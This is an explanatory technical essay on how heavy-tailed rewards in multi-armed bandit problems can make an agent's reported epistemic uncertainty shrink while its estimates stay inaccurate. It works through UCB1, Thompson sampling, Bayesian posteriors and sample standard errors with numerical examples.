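# How heavy-tailed rewards can make an agent's epistemic uncertainty shrink for the wrong reasons

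## Bandits, heavy-tailed rewards and two kinds of uncertainty

An agent that learns by trial and error has to decide which options to try more. Many algorithms do this by estimating each option's average reward and how far off that estimate could be. The second quantity measures epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more data could remove. It usually falls as the agent tries the option more, and once it is low, the agent has little reason to keep exploring that option.

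Heavy-tailed rewards can make an agent's reported uncertainty a poor measure of what it has learned. Rewards are heavy-tailed when extreme values are frequent enough to dominate averages, so that a few rare payoffs account for much of an option's value. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti and Metelli, 2026) lists financial investment, online advertising and network management as settings that produce such rewards. An agent may go a long time without seeing a large payoff, or may see one early by chance. In either case, its reported uncertainty can shrink while its estimate is still far from the option's true value. The multi-armed bandit is the simplest setting that shows this effect.

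### The bandit problem

A "one-armed bandit" is an old name for a slot machine. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) describe a gambler at a machine with several levers, or arms, in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*. Each arm gives a random payout from its own distribution. The gambler does not know the distributions and can learn about an arm only by pulling it, which uses up a pull that could have gone to another arm. A website has the same problem when it chooses which banner ad to show the next visitor, with a click as the reward.

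Formally, there are K arms, and arm i has an unknown mean reward μᵢ. In each of T rounds the agent picks one arm and sees one reward from it, and nothing from the others. Researchers score the agent by its regret, the expected reward it gives up by not pulling the best arm every time. If Δᵢ is the gap between the best mean and μᵢ, then

regret = Σ Δᵢ × (expected number of pulls of arm i).

The formula uses mean rewards, so pulling the best arm adds no regret and pulling a worse arm adds some, whatever reward the agent happens to receive. If an agent settles on a worse arm for good, its regret grows in proportion to T.

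### Choosing with an estimate of uncertainty

A greedy agent, which always pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far, works badly. Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms that pay either 1 or 0. The agent has pulled the first arm 1,000 times and won 600 times, the second arm 1,000 times and won 400 times, and the third arm five times and won twice. A greedy agent will probably keep pulling the first arm forever. Ignoring the second arm is reasonable, because its mean is almost certainly below 0.6. But five pulls are too few to estimate the third arm's mean well, and the greedy agent will never find out whether that arm is better than the first.

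Upper confidence bounds (UCB) are one remedy. The agent adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, with larger bonuses for arms it has pulled less, and pulls the arm with the highest total. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) calls the principle "optimism in face of uncertainty", meaning that the agent works out which environments are consistent with the data and acts as if the most favourable one were real. An arm can have the highest total because its average is high or because the agent has hardly explored it, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out that either is a good reason to pull it.

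The best-known version is UCB1, from *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002). After t pulls in total, an arm that has been pulled s times gets the bonus √(2 ln t / s). The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the average of s rewards between 0 and 1 has a chance of at most e^(−2sc²) of falling c or more below its mean. Setting c to the bonus makes that chance t⁻⁴, small enough that such errors add only a constant number of pulls over the whole run. In the three-arm example the bonuses are about 0.12, 0.12 and 1.74, so UCB1 pulls the third arm next.

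Auer and colleagues proved that, over n rounds, UCB1 pulls an arm with gap Δ at most 8 ln n / Δ² times on average, plus a constant of about 4.3. For a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, that is at most about 299 pulls. Regret therefore grows only logarithmically, and Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that no algorithm that does well across all bandit problems can achieve slower growth. The UCB1 proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

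Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for a problem about clinical trials, uses a random draw where UCB uses a bonus. The agent keeps a posterior for each arm, which is a probability distribution over the arm's possible mean rewards, given a prior and the rewards so far. In each round it draws one value from each posterior and pulls the arm with the highest draw. For the three arms above, with a prior that treats every mean between 0 and 1 as equally likely, Russo and colleagues give the probabilities of a pull as 0.82, practically 0, and 0.18. Those are also the posterior probabilities that each arm is the best, so the agent rarely explores an arm that is unlikely to be the best. They also warn that the draw is commonly misread as a plausible reward, when it is a plausible value for the mean.

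A wide posterior thus encourages exploration, as a large bonus does. Under both methods, the agent stops choosing an arm when the arm's estimated reward is low and its reported uncertainty is small. If the reported uncertainty is too small, the agent stops too early.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The warning about means and rewards depends on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of single outcomes, which remains however much the agent learns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the contrast by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure about that as about a coin toss, but a dictionary can remove only the uncertainty about the word.

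A coin of unknown bias involves both kinds. Let θ be its chance of heads, and suppose that at the start every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After 10 flips with 5 heads, the posterior for θ has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.14. After 1,000 flips with 500 heads, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 0.016. The forecast for the next flip has not changed at all. It is heads with probability 0.5 both times, with a variance of 0.25 (counting heads as 1 and tails as 0). What has changed is the make-up of that variance. By the law of total variance,

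Var(next flip) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ),

where E[θ(1 − θ)] is the aleatoric part and Var(θ) the epistemic part. The epistemic part is 7.7% of the total after 10 flips and 0.1% after 1,000. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, apply the same split to the outputs of language models.

For a bandit arm, the spread of individual rewards is aleatoric uncertainty, and uncertainty about the arm's mean reward is epistemic. Exploration can reduce only the epistemic part, because pulling an arm doesn't change its reward distribution. Defining epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data can reduce works well enough for the mean of an arm that the agent can pull at will, though *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes that definition.

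### Heavy tails

For the coin, the error of the estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of flips, so a hundred times as many flips reduces the error to about a tenth. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that no estimator improves on that rate for coin tossing and many other problems. For averages of rewards, the 1/√n rate relies on a finite variance, which heavy-tailed rewards may not have.

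Moments are the usual way to describe how heavy a tail is. If X is the reward, its moment of order k is the average of |X|^k. Higher orders give more weight to extreme rewards, and the variance is finite exactly when the moment of order 2 is. Suppose the probability of a reward above x falls off like x^(−α) for large x. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The probability density falls off like x^(−α−1), so the moment of order k is an area under a curve that falls off like x^(k−α−1), which is finite only when k is below α. If α is above 2, the variance is finite. If α is above 1 but at most 2, the mean is finite but the variance is not. If α is 1 or below, even the mean is infinite, so a bandit algorithm has no finite mean to estimate.

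Most bandit theory assumes that rewards are not heavy-tailed. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi observed in *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) that the vast majority of authors assumed sub-Gaussian rewards, whose tails fall at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. Bubeck and colleagues assumed only a finite moment of order 1 + ε, where 0 < ε ≤ 1, and Genalti and Metelli still define heavy-tailed bandits that way. Probability theory has a broader definition, which also includes distributions with every moment finite, such as the log-normal.

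### Two risky arms and a safe one

Three arms are enough to show what goes wrong.

| Arm | Reward from one pull | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackpot arm | 1,000 with probability 1 in 1,000, otherwise 0 | 1 | 31.6 |
| Pareto arm | at least 1/3, with tail index 1.5 | 1 | infinite |
| Safe arm | always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The jackpot arm's variance is 1,000² × 0.001 − 1² = 999, which gives a standard deviation of about 31.6. No reward exceeds 1,000, so every moment is finite and the arm is not strictly heavy-tailed. With enough data its average behaves like any other, but that takes several thousand pulls. The chance of seeing no jackpot is 90% after 100 pulls, 37% after 1,000 and still 5% after 3,000. Below about 1,000 pulls, the arm behaves like a heavy-tailed one, because the expected number of jackpots is less than one and the arm's entire mean comes from an event that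 the agent may never have observed.

Bubeck and colleagues earlier used bounded arms like this to prove a limit on what any algorithm can achieve with heavy-tailed rewards. The reward from each of their two arms is either 0 or a rare prize, and the prize gets larger and rarer as the means of the arms get closer together.

The Pareto arm is heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Its reward exceeds x with probability (1/(3x))^1.5, for any x of at least 1/3. A Pareto distribution with minimum m and tail index α has mean αm/(α − 1), which here is 1.5 × (1/3) / 0.5 = 1. Half of the arm's rewards are below 0.53, which is hardly more than the safe arm gives, and 81% are below the mean.

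The large rewards make up the difference. The top fraction p of rewards lies above the threshold m·p^(−1/α). Integrating x times the density above that threshold, and dividing by the mean, gives their share of the mean as p^(1 − 1/α), or p^(1/3) for this arm. So the top 1% of rewards, those above about 7.2, contribute 0.01^(1/3) = 21.5% of the mean, and the top 0.1%, those above about 33, contribute 10%. For a light-tailed exponential distribution with the same mean, the shares are 5.6% and 0.8%.

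After 100 pulls of the Pareto arm, an agent has a 37% chance of having seen no rewards from the top 1% of the distribution, and a 90% chance of having seen none from the top 0.1%. Its average reward converges to the true mean, but the typical error shrinks only as n^(−1/3). Collecting a hundred times as much data therefore cuts the error by a factor of about 4.6, compared with 10 for rewards with finite variance.

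Both risky arms have twice the expected reward of the safe arm, so each pull of the safe arm adds 0.5 to regret. An agent that retreats to it for 1,000 rounds gives up 500 in expected reward. The jackpot arm can prompt this retreat because its average is still 0 after 99 zeros. Do and Nguyen (2026) point out in *Visible Tails* that a run of small rewards may come from a poor arm or from an excellent arm whose large rewards have not appeared yet. Genalti and Metelli add that guarding against missed large rewards takes extra exploration, which is unnecessary if the arm is poor.

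Now suppose the hundredth pull pays 1,000 after 99 zeros. The arm's average jumps from 0 to 10, which is twenty times what the safe arm pays and ten times the jackpot arm's true mean. About 9% of agents that pull the jackpot arm 100 times will see exactly one jackpot. But arms with other means can produce the same record. An arm that pays 1,000 one time in 100 has a mean of 10 and gives exactly one payment in 100 pulls with probability 37%. An arm that pays 1,000 one time in 10,000 has a mean of 0.1, lower than the safe arm's, and gives exactly one payment with probability 1%. The agent has to decide what to believe about the arm's mean, and how sure to be, from a record that all three arms can produce.

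## When a fall in uncertainty reflects knowledge

After 99 zeros and a jackpot, an agent updates its estimate of the arm's mean and its reported uncertainty about that estimate. Its actual error is the distance between the estimate and the true mean, which the agent can't observe. Reported uncertainty depends on the agent's assumptions about the arm, which may not match the arm's real rewards, so either reported uncertainty or actual error can fall without the other.

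An agent's reported uncertainty falls for a sound reason if its estimates have become correspondingly more accurate, and for a wrong reason if it would have fallen just as much without that gain in accuracy.

### Testing a reported uncertainty

A single run cannot show whether a fall in uncertainty reflects knowledge. Suppose that 1,000 pulls of the jackpot arm bring exactly one jackpot. The average reward then equals the true mean of 1, so the error is zero. But the agent was just as likely to see no jackpot (the chance of either is 37%), and the average would then have been 0. The agent's uncertainty should therefore be compared with the typical error over many runs. For the jackpot arm, the root-mean-square error after 1,000 pulls is about 1, as large as the mean. The Pareto arm's rewards have infinite variance, so its root-mean-square error is infinite after any number of pulls, and the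 median error is a better measure.

One test is whether reported uncertainty falls at the same rate as the typical error. Many formulas make it fall as 1/√n, which is too fast for the Pareto arm, whose typical error falls only as n^(−1/3). An uncertainty estimate that was right at 100 pulls is too small by a factor of 2.2 at 10,000 pulls and 4.6 at a million.

Another test is coverage, which is how often an agent's intervals contain the true mean. Over many runs, about 90% of its 90% intervals should do so. Good coverage proves little on its own, since an interval from 0 to 1,000 always contains the jackpot arm's mean. It can also hide failures in the runs that matter, those with a jackpot. About 90% of runs of 100 pulls contain no jackpot, so an agent could reach 90% coverage with intervals that are right in all of those runs and wrong in every run with a jackpot. Measuring coverage separately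 for the two groups of runs would reveal this failure.

Another test is whether the reported uncertainty would have fallen just as much after an uninformative pull, one whose result was equally probable under every mean the agent still considers possible. By Bayes' theorem, such a result should leave the agent's beliefs unchanged. If the reported uncertainty falls anyway, it is tracking the number of pulls. That can be harmless when every pull is equally informative, because a count is then a good measure of knowledge, but heavy-tailed rewards make some pulls much more informative than others.

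In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on neural networks. They trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of a dataset, expecting estimates of epistemic uncertainty to fall as the data grew. In a second experiment, they shuffled the labels of a growing share of the examples, expecting the same estimates to stay roughly level. No method perfectly separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty on the datasets tested. Some epistemic estimates did not fall steadily with more data, and others rose with label noise. When all the labels were random, the entropy-based estimates fell even though there was nothing to learn from the labels, so the fall did not reflect knowledge.

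The label-noise test doesn't carry over directly to a bandit arm, because noisier rewards leave an agent less certain of the arm's mean. If the rewards have standard deviation σ, the error of their average after n pulls is typically about σ/√n. Reported uncertainty should therefore increase with noise by the right amount. Researchers can check that amount when the exact posterior is known, as in some benchmarks.

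### How a correct Bayesian agent responds

A Bayesian agent reports the spread of its posterior for the arm's mean μ. The law of total variance, which split the variance of the coin forecast into two parts, also governs how this spread changes with the next reward:

Var(μ) = E[Var(μ | next reward)] + Var(E[μ | next reward]).

The left side is the agent's variance before the pull. On the right, the first term is the average variance it will have afterwards, and the second is the variance of its new estimate. A variance cannot be negative, so on average the pull lowers the agent's variance or leaves it unchanged. This average is over all the rewards the agent might see, weighted by the agent's own probabilities.

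A particular reward can still raise the variance. *Adding more information can make the variance go up* (2011), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains this effect. Suppose the agent knows that the jackpot arm's prize is 1,000 and is unsure only of the chance of getting it on each pull. Its prior for that chance is Beta(1, 999), which works like an earlier record of 1 jackpot and 999 zeros and so has the correct average, 1 in 1,000. Each new jackpot adds 1 to the first number and each zero adds 1 to the second.

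After 99 zeros the posterior is Beta(1, 1098), and the agent's estimate of the mean reward is 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.91. If the hundredth pull gives another zero, the standard deviation falls to 0.908. If it gives a jackpot, the estimate doubles to 1.82 and the standard deviation rises to 1.28, so the variance nearly doubles. The agent assigns the jackpot a probability of 1 in 1,099, so the variance falls by 0.09% on average across the two outcomes, as the law of total variance requires. An agent that reasons correctly from these assumptions therefore becomes less sure of the mean after a jackpot and very slightly surer after a zero.

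The guarantee depends on the agent's probabilities being right. If the arm really gave a reward twice in 1,000 pulls, the expected variance after the next pull would be higher than before.

Cook (2026), in *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?*, gives a condition for a Beta(a, b) prior. A success always reduces the variance if b is at most 2a, and for any b there is some a small enough that a success raises it. A success therefore raises the variance only if it is surprising, as a jackpot is when a is 1 and b is 1,098. In a related post, *Posterior variance*, Cook (2026) adds that "precision", which here amounts to a count of real and prior observations, always increases in this model, even when the variance rises. An agent that based its reported uncertainty on that count would therefore report a fall after the jackpot, even though its posterior variance had nearly doubled.

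The most common textbook model always behaves in that way. It treats rewards as normally distributed with a known variance σ² and starts from a normal prior for the mean with variance τ₀. As *BAM* (2022), a paper on Bayesian learning with a memory of past data, sets out, the posterior variance after N rewards is

σ²τ₀ / (σ² + Nτ₀).

The rewards do not appear in the formula. Suppose a second agent uses the normal model with the jackpot arm's true variance, 999, and reaches the hundredth pull with the same estimate and standard deviation as the beta agent, both 0.91. A jackpot then moves its estimate to 1.74, close to the beta agent's 1.82, but its posterior variance falls by only 0.08%, just as it would after a zero. This fall is nearly correct on average for a pull of this arm, but badly wrong for a pull that pays a jackpot. If the rewards were normal with that variance, the same fall would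 be correct after every pull.

In models that allow for heavy tails, uncertainty can depend on the size of a reward. Gelman's post gives the example of a t distribution with few degrees of freedom, which is equivalent to a mixture of normal distributions with the same mean and different variances. An extreme value is evidence for the high-variance components, so it can leave the analyst less certain. The posterior's skew also affects how uncertainty changes. For normally distributed noise, *"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes* (2024) derives formulas which imply that, as the observation increases, the posterior variance changes at a rate equal to the posterior's third cumulant, a measure of skew, divided by the noise variance. A surprise in the direction of the posterior's longer tail therefore raises the variance. The same pattern holds for the jackpot arm, although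 its rewards aren't normal, because the posterior for its mean has a long right tail and a jackpot is evidence for values in that tail.

An agent may also be unsure what kind of event it has seen. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) analyses an agent that weighs three explanations of an observation: the underlying mean has changed, the observation is an outlier, or it is ordinary. The agent's total variance includes the spread between its estimates under each explanation. Suppose its estimate is 1, it sees a reward of 1,000, and it considers only a changed mean (new estimate 1,000) and an outlier (estimate still 1). At even odds, the gap between these estimates adds a standard deviation of about 500. At 99 to 1 in favour of a change, it adds about 99. An agent certain of a change reports no uncertainty, because the model assumes that one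 observation fixes the new mean exactly. If the reward came from a jackpot arm, whose mean has not changed, that agent would be sure of an estimate 1,000 times too high.

### Three quantities called information

Researchers describe at least three quantities as the information gained from an observation: the drop in variance, the drop in entropy, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. Entropy is the average of −log p over a distribution with density p, and it is larger when the distribution is more spread out. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log(posterior/prior) under the posterior, and it measures how much the agent's beliefs have changed. *Decomposing information into copying versus transformation* (2019) calls this divergence Bayesian surprise and describes it as the amount of information the agent has acquired.

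The table below gives the three quantities for the beta agent's hundredth pull, along with the squared change in the estimate. Entropy and surprise are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Quantity | After a jackpot | After another zero | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in variance | −0.82 | 0.0015 | 0.00075 |
| Squared change in the estimate | 0.82 | 0.0000007 | 0.00075 |
| Drop in entropy | −0.58 | 0.0009 | 0.00038 |
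| Bayesian surprise | 0.42 | 0.0000004 | 0.00038 |

The jackpot's Bayesian surprise is about a million times that of a zero. The agent learns that jackpots are probably more common than it had thought, but variance and entropy both rise because a much wider range of means is now plausible.

*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) proves that each valid measure of information pairs with exactly one valid measure of uncertainty, and that the expected fall in uncertainty always equals the expected information. A measure of uncertainty is valid if it is the expected loss from not knowing the truth in some decision problem, and a measure of information is valid if it is the value of a piece of news in some decision problem. If the loss is squared error, the uncertainty is the variance and the value of news is the squared change in the estimate. Entropy pairs with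 Kullback–Leibler divergence in the same way. The fall in uncertainty and the information are guaranteed to be equal only in expectation, so they can differ after an unusual result such as a jackpot.

Neuroscientists found the same split when measuring how much a single stimulus reveals. *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* (Bezzi, 2018) compares four proposed measures, including surprise, which is never negative, and the drop in entropy, which can be. In Bezzi's example, a brain cell fires at a variable rate when a rat is in one spot on a track and stays silent elsewhere. That spot is the most informative place on the track when measured by surprise, but it can be the least informative when measured by the drop in entropy, because the cell's response is less predictable there.

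Roche and Shogenji, in *Information and Inaccuracy*, argue that a drop in uncertainty is the wrong measure of what a finding is worth. They imagine five rival hypotheses, one with probability 0.6 and the others with 0.1 each. One experimental result makes all five equally likely. Entropy rises from 1.77 to 2.32 bits, but a researcher who had trusted the leading hypothesis has learned something important. Another result swaps the probabilities of the leading hypothesis and one rival. Entropy stays the same, but the Bayesian surprise is 1.29 bits. Their argument about the value of a finding is convincing, and it also implies that a high surprise score doesn't show that the agent has become more certain, or that it should be.

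The difference matters for agents that receive a bonus for learning. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) introduce their exploration bonus as Bayesian surprise, but then write it as a drop in entropy for a single observed transition. After a jackpot, Bayesian surprise would give the beta agent a bonus of 0.42, while the drop in entropy would give it a penalty of 0.58. The problem disappears if the agent computes the expected bonus before it acts, as it does in Caron and colleagues' planning method. *Bayesian Expected Uncertainty Reduction (B-EUR) Model* (Honda, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2026) also uses an expectation, defining the value of trying a design option as the expected drop in entropy. Caron and colleagues also prove that their bonus shrinks to zero as the agent learns, but the proof assumes normally distributed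 noise.

### One reward, two opposite changes

The beta agent knew the size of the prize. If an agent has to learn how heavy the tail is, a large reward can reduce its uncertainty about the tail and increase its uncertainty about the mean.

Suppose an agent doesn't know the tail index α of a Pareto arm whose smallest possible reward is 1. A reward x has density αx^(−α−1), and the mean reward is α/(α − 1) when α is above 1. The agent's prior for α is a gamma distribution with shape 20 and rate 8, which has mean 20/8 = 2.5 and standard deviation √20/8 ≈ 0.56. As a function of α, the density of x is proportional to α·e^(−α ln x), so the posterior after observing x is also a gamma distribution, with 1 added to the shape and ln x added to the rate.

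Now the arm gives a reward of e⁸, or about 2,981. Since ln x is 8, the posterior has shape 21 and rate 16. The agent's beliefs change as follows.

| | Before the reward | After the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the tail index | 2.5 | 1.31 |
| Standard deviation of the tail index | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Probability that the variance is infinite (α ≤ 2) | 19% | 98% |
| Probability that the mean is infinite (α ≤ 1) | 0.03% | 13% |
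| 90% interval for the mean reward | 1.4 to 2.5 | 2.2 to infinity |

The standard deviation of the agent's beliefs about the tail index has almost halved. The entropy of those beliefs has fallen by 0.67 nats, and the Bayesian surprise is 3.4 nats. By all three measures, the agent has gained information. But its interval for the mean reward, which was about 1.1 wide, now has no upper bound.

This happens because the mean is very sensitive to the index when the index is close to 1, and the reward moved the agent's beliefs toward that region. At α = 2.5 the mean is 1.67, and a change of 0.1 in the index barely affects it. At α = 1.3 the mean is 4.3, and lowering the index by 0.1 raises the mean to 6.

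Even the fall in the standard deviation largely reflects a lower average index. The standard deviation was 22.4% of the average index before the reward and 21.8% after it, so in proportional terms the agent knows the index about as well as before. A reward of 1, the smallest possible, would have raised the standard deviation slightly, from 0.56 to 0.57. With this prior, any reward above about 1.22 lowers it, and larger rewards lower it more.

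The example is extreme, since before the pull the agent gave a reward this large a probability of about one in a million. Smaller surprises shift the agent's beliefs in the same direction. The agent gave a reward above e³, or about 20, a probability of about 1 in 580. Seeing a reward of that size reduces the standard deviation of the index to 0.42 and raises the probability of an infinite mean from 0.03% to 0.5%.

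The law of total variance does not apply here, because it requires a finite variance. The agent's prior assigns a small probability to an infinite mean, so the variance of its beliefs about the mean is not finite before or after the reward. Intervals can still measure the agent's uncertainty, which is one reason to prefer them for heavy-tailed arms.

### Disagreement over what epistemic uncertainty is

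The Pareto agent's uncertainty fell for some quantities and rose for others. Even for a single quantity, researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. The main candidates are posterior spread, reducible risk and disagreement among models.

Posterior spread is the usual Bayesian choice. An agent can compute it from its prior, model and data without knowing the truth, and Bayes' theorem determines how it should change. But it is only as good as the model. After the beta agent and the normal agent saw the same jackpot, one agent's variance nearly doubled while the other's fell. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) stresses that an action can be optimal under an agent's beliefs even when those beliefs match reality poorly.

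Reducible risk starts from a decision and its cost. Suppose the agent predicts the next reward X with a number m and pays the squared error. Its expected loss is

E[(X − m)²] = Var(X) + (m − μ)².

No amount of data removes the first term. The second term is the square of the agent's actual error, which the agent could eliminate by learning μ. This second term fits the usual description of epistemic uncertainty as what more data could remove, and it ties uncertainty to consequences. But the agent can't calculate it without already knowing μ.

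Bickford Smith and colleagues start from the agent's own uncertainty, measured by the loss it expects, and define the reducible part as the amount by which unlimited further data from the real process would lower it on average. They use an average because a single observation can raise the uncertainty. The definition works for any learning method, but the agent doesn't know the real process and has to simulate future data from its own model. An agent whose model leaves out jackpots will not simulate any. Even in very simple problems with exact inference, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that a popular estimate of this long-run reduction could be far off when data were scarce. They conclude that uncertainty alone is not a reliable guide to whether a model deserves trust, and that somebody has to check it against outside evidence.

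Disagreement among models is the easiest of the three to compute. The agent trains several models on the same task and measures how much their predictions differ. Caron and colleagues show that if the models stand in for samples from the posterior, their disagreement equals the expected information gain, so the method has a Bayesian justification. But the models may all be wrong together. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, point out that disagreement captures only uncertainty among the hypotheses that the models already represent. They also show that the uncertainty it can add is at most log M for M models, or 1.6 nats for five. Five models trained on the same 99 zeros can easily all predict that the jackpot arm is worthless.

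Judging whether heavy-tailed rewards shrink uncertainty for the wrong reasons requires comparing the uncertainty an agent reports with a separate standard. The reported uncertainty may come from a posterior, an ensemble or a count of pulls, and the standard is the typical actual error together with coverage. One quantity alone would not be enough. If epistemic uncertainty meant only the posterior spread under the agent's own model, a correctly computed fall could never be wrong. If it meant the squared actual error, every fall would be a real gain in accuracy, though perhaps a lucky one.

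It is also about uncertainty over the arm's mean, because regret depends on means. After a reward of 2,981, the Pareto agent could truthfully report that it was surer of the tail index. If it used its uncertainty about the tail index to decide how much more to explore the arm, it would explore less just when the arm's mean had become much harder to estimate.

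## What one jackpot does to simple uncertainty estimates

The beta agent responds sensibly to a jackpot because its model fits the arm. Most bandit algorithms use simpler formulas, which compute an uncertainty width from the rewards so far or from their number alone. A jackpot has very different effects on the width depending on the formula.

Suppose an agent pulls the jackpot arm 1,000 times and sees 99 zeros, a jackpot on pull 100, and then 900 more zeros. It could measure its uncertainty about the arm's mean in any of these ways:

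- the standard deviation of a Gaussian posterior, which assumes normal rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and starts from a prior for the mean centred on 0 with standard deviation 10
- the UCB1 bonus
- the sample standard error, which is the standard deviation of the observed rewards divided by √n

| | After 99 zeros | After the jackpot (pull 100) | After 900 more zeros (pull 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
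| Average reward | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Actual error | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Gaussian posterior | 0.1005 | 0.1000 | 0.0316 |
| UCB1 bonus | 0.305 | 0.303 | 0.118 |
| Sample standard error | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| True standard error | 3.18 | 3.16 | 1.00 |

The UCB1 row assumes that the agent has pulled no other arm. The true standard error is 31.6/√n, which the agent can't calculate without knowing the arm's true reward variance.

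The jackpot makes the actual error nine times as large, but the width of the Gaussian posterior and the UCB1 bonus both shrink slightly. An agent with the Gaussian posterior now estimates the mean as 10.0 ± 0.1, which is about 90 reported standard deviations from the true mean. The sample standard error jumps from 0 to 10 and falls sharply only during the 900 zeros that follow. The claim that outliers shrink an agent's uncertainty is therefore true only for some estimators and at some stages.

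### Widths that depend only on the number of pulls

*Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single parameter θ, the reward variance the agent assumes, in both the Gaussian posterior and the UCB bonus. Under a flat prior, the posterior variance after N pulls is θ/N. The bonus is √(2θ ln t / N), which matches UCB1's when θ is 1. Neither formula contains the observed rewards, so with θ = 1 the hundredth pull reduces the posterior standard deviation from 0.1005 to 0.1000 whether the reward is 1,000 or 0.

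The agent responds to the jackpot only by moving its estimate of the mean, because it holds the noise level fixed. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 makes a reward of 1,000 practically impossible, so an observer would conclude that the noise level is wrong.

Its intervals fail the coverage test badly. After 100 pulls, the 90% interval extends about 0.16 on either side of the estimate. The estimate can only be about 0, 10, 20 and so on, depending on the number of jackpots, so the interval never contains the true mean of 1. After 1,000 pulls, it contains the mean only in the 37% of runs with exactly one jackpot.

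Giving the agent the arm's true variance corrects the size of the width, but the width still responds wrongly to a jackpot, as it did for the normal agent earlier. After the jackpot, the estimate is 9.1, which is still 2.7 reported standard deviations too high.

Researchers sometimes widen a posterior on purpose. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, raise the likelihood of the data to a power α below 1. For normal rewards this has the same effect as dividing the assumed variance by α, so an agent that assumes a variance of 1 would need an α of about 1/999 for the jackpot arm. Jaiswal and colleagues use tempering for a different problem. They study linear bandits, in which the arms share d unknown parameters, and set α in proportion to 1/d so that optimistic draws stay common enough. Somebody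 has to choose α, and for normal rewards the width of the posterior still doesn't depend on the rewards the agent observes.

The UCB1 guarantee covers only rewards between 0 and 1. Rescaling the formula for rewards between 0 and 1,000 restores the guarantee for any distribution on that range, but it also multiplies the bonus by 1,000, which makes it nearly useless here. After 100 pulls, the bonus is 303, almost a hundred times the true standard error. It would take about 150 million pulls to fall below 0.5, the gap between the jackpot arm and the safe arm.

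### Why the average equals its standard error

The entries of 10 and 1 for the sample standard error match the averages above them exactly. This happens for any prize and any number of pulls, as long as the record contains one jackpot and otherwise zeros. Let J be the prize. The average is J/n, and the sum of squared deviations from it is

J² − n(J/n)² = J²(1 − 1/n) = J²(n − 1)/n.

Dividing by n − 1 gives the sample variance, J²/n. Dividing again by n and taking the square root gives the standard error:

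standard error = √(J²/n²) = J/n = average reward.

An agent that has seen exactly one jackpot reports a standard error equal to its estimate: 10 ± 10 after 100 pulls and 1 ± 1 after 1,000. As the zeros accumulate, the reported error falls as 1/n, while the true standard error falls only as 1/√n. The reported error is about three times too large at 100 pulls, correct at 1,000, and too small after that. In 15% of runs, the agent has still seen only one jackpot after 3,000 pulls and reports 0.33 ± 0.33. The true standard error is then 0.58, and the true mean of 1 is two reported standard errors above the estimate.

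The fast fall is partly justified, though, because each zero is evidence against a high jackpot rate. A Bayesian agent that knew the prize and gave the jackpot rate p a prior proportional to 1/p would have almost exactly the same estimate and standard deviation after one jackpot. The beta agent has a more informative prior, and its standard deviation falls from 1.28 to 0.71 over the same 900 zeros. But 0.33 ± 0.33 is still misleading, because a single jackpot provides little information about the rate, and an interval symmetric around the estimate doesn't show how much higher the rate could be.

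With k jackpots in n pulls, the same algebra gives

standard error / average = √((n − k) / (k(n − 1))) ≈ 1/√k

when jackpots are rare. The number of pulls has almost dropped out. For relative accuracy, the effective sample size is the number of jackpots, and a standard error of 10% takes about 100 of them, or 100,000 pulls.

A second jackpot increases the agent's absolute uncertainty but reduces its relative uncertainty. If it arrives on pull 1,001, the standard error rises from 1.00 to 1.41, but the average doubles to 2, so the relative error falls from 100% to 71%. The standard error is the relevant measure for choosing between arms because regret depends on differences between means.

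More generally, a new reward raises the sample standard error exactly when its distance from the current average is more than

√(2(n + 1)/n)

sample standard deviations, which is about 1.4 when n is large. (This follows from comparing the sum of squared deviations before and after the new reward.) No reward that deserves the name of outlier can lower this estimate when it arrives. It can, however, make later surprises look ordinary. After the jackpot on pull 100, the sample standard deviation is 100, and any reward up to about 152 would lower the standard error.

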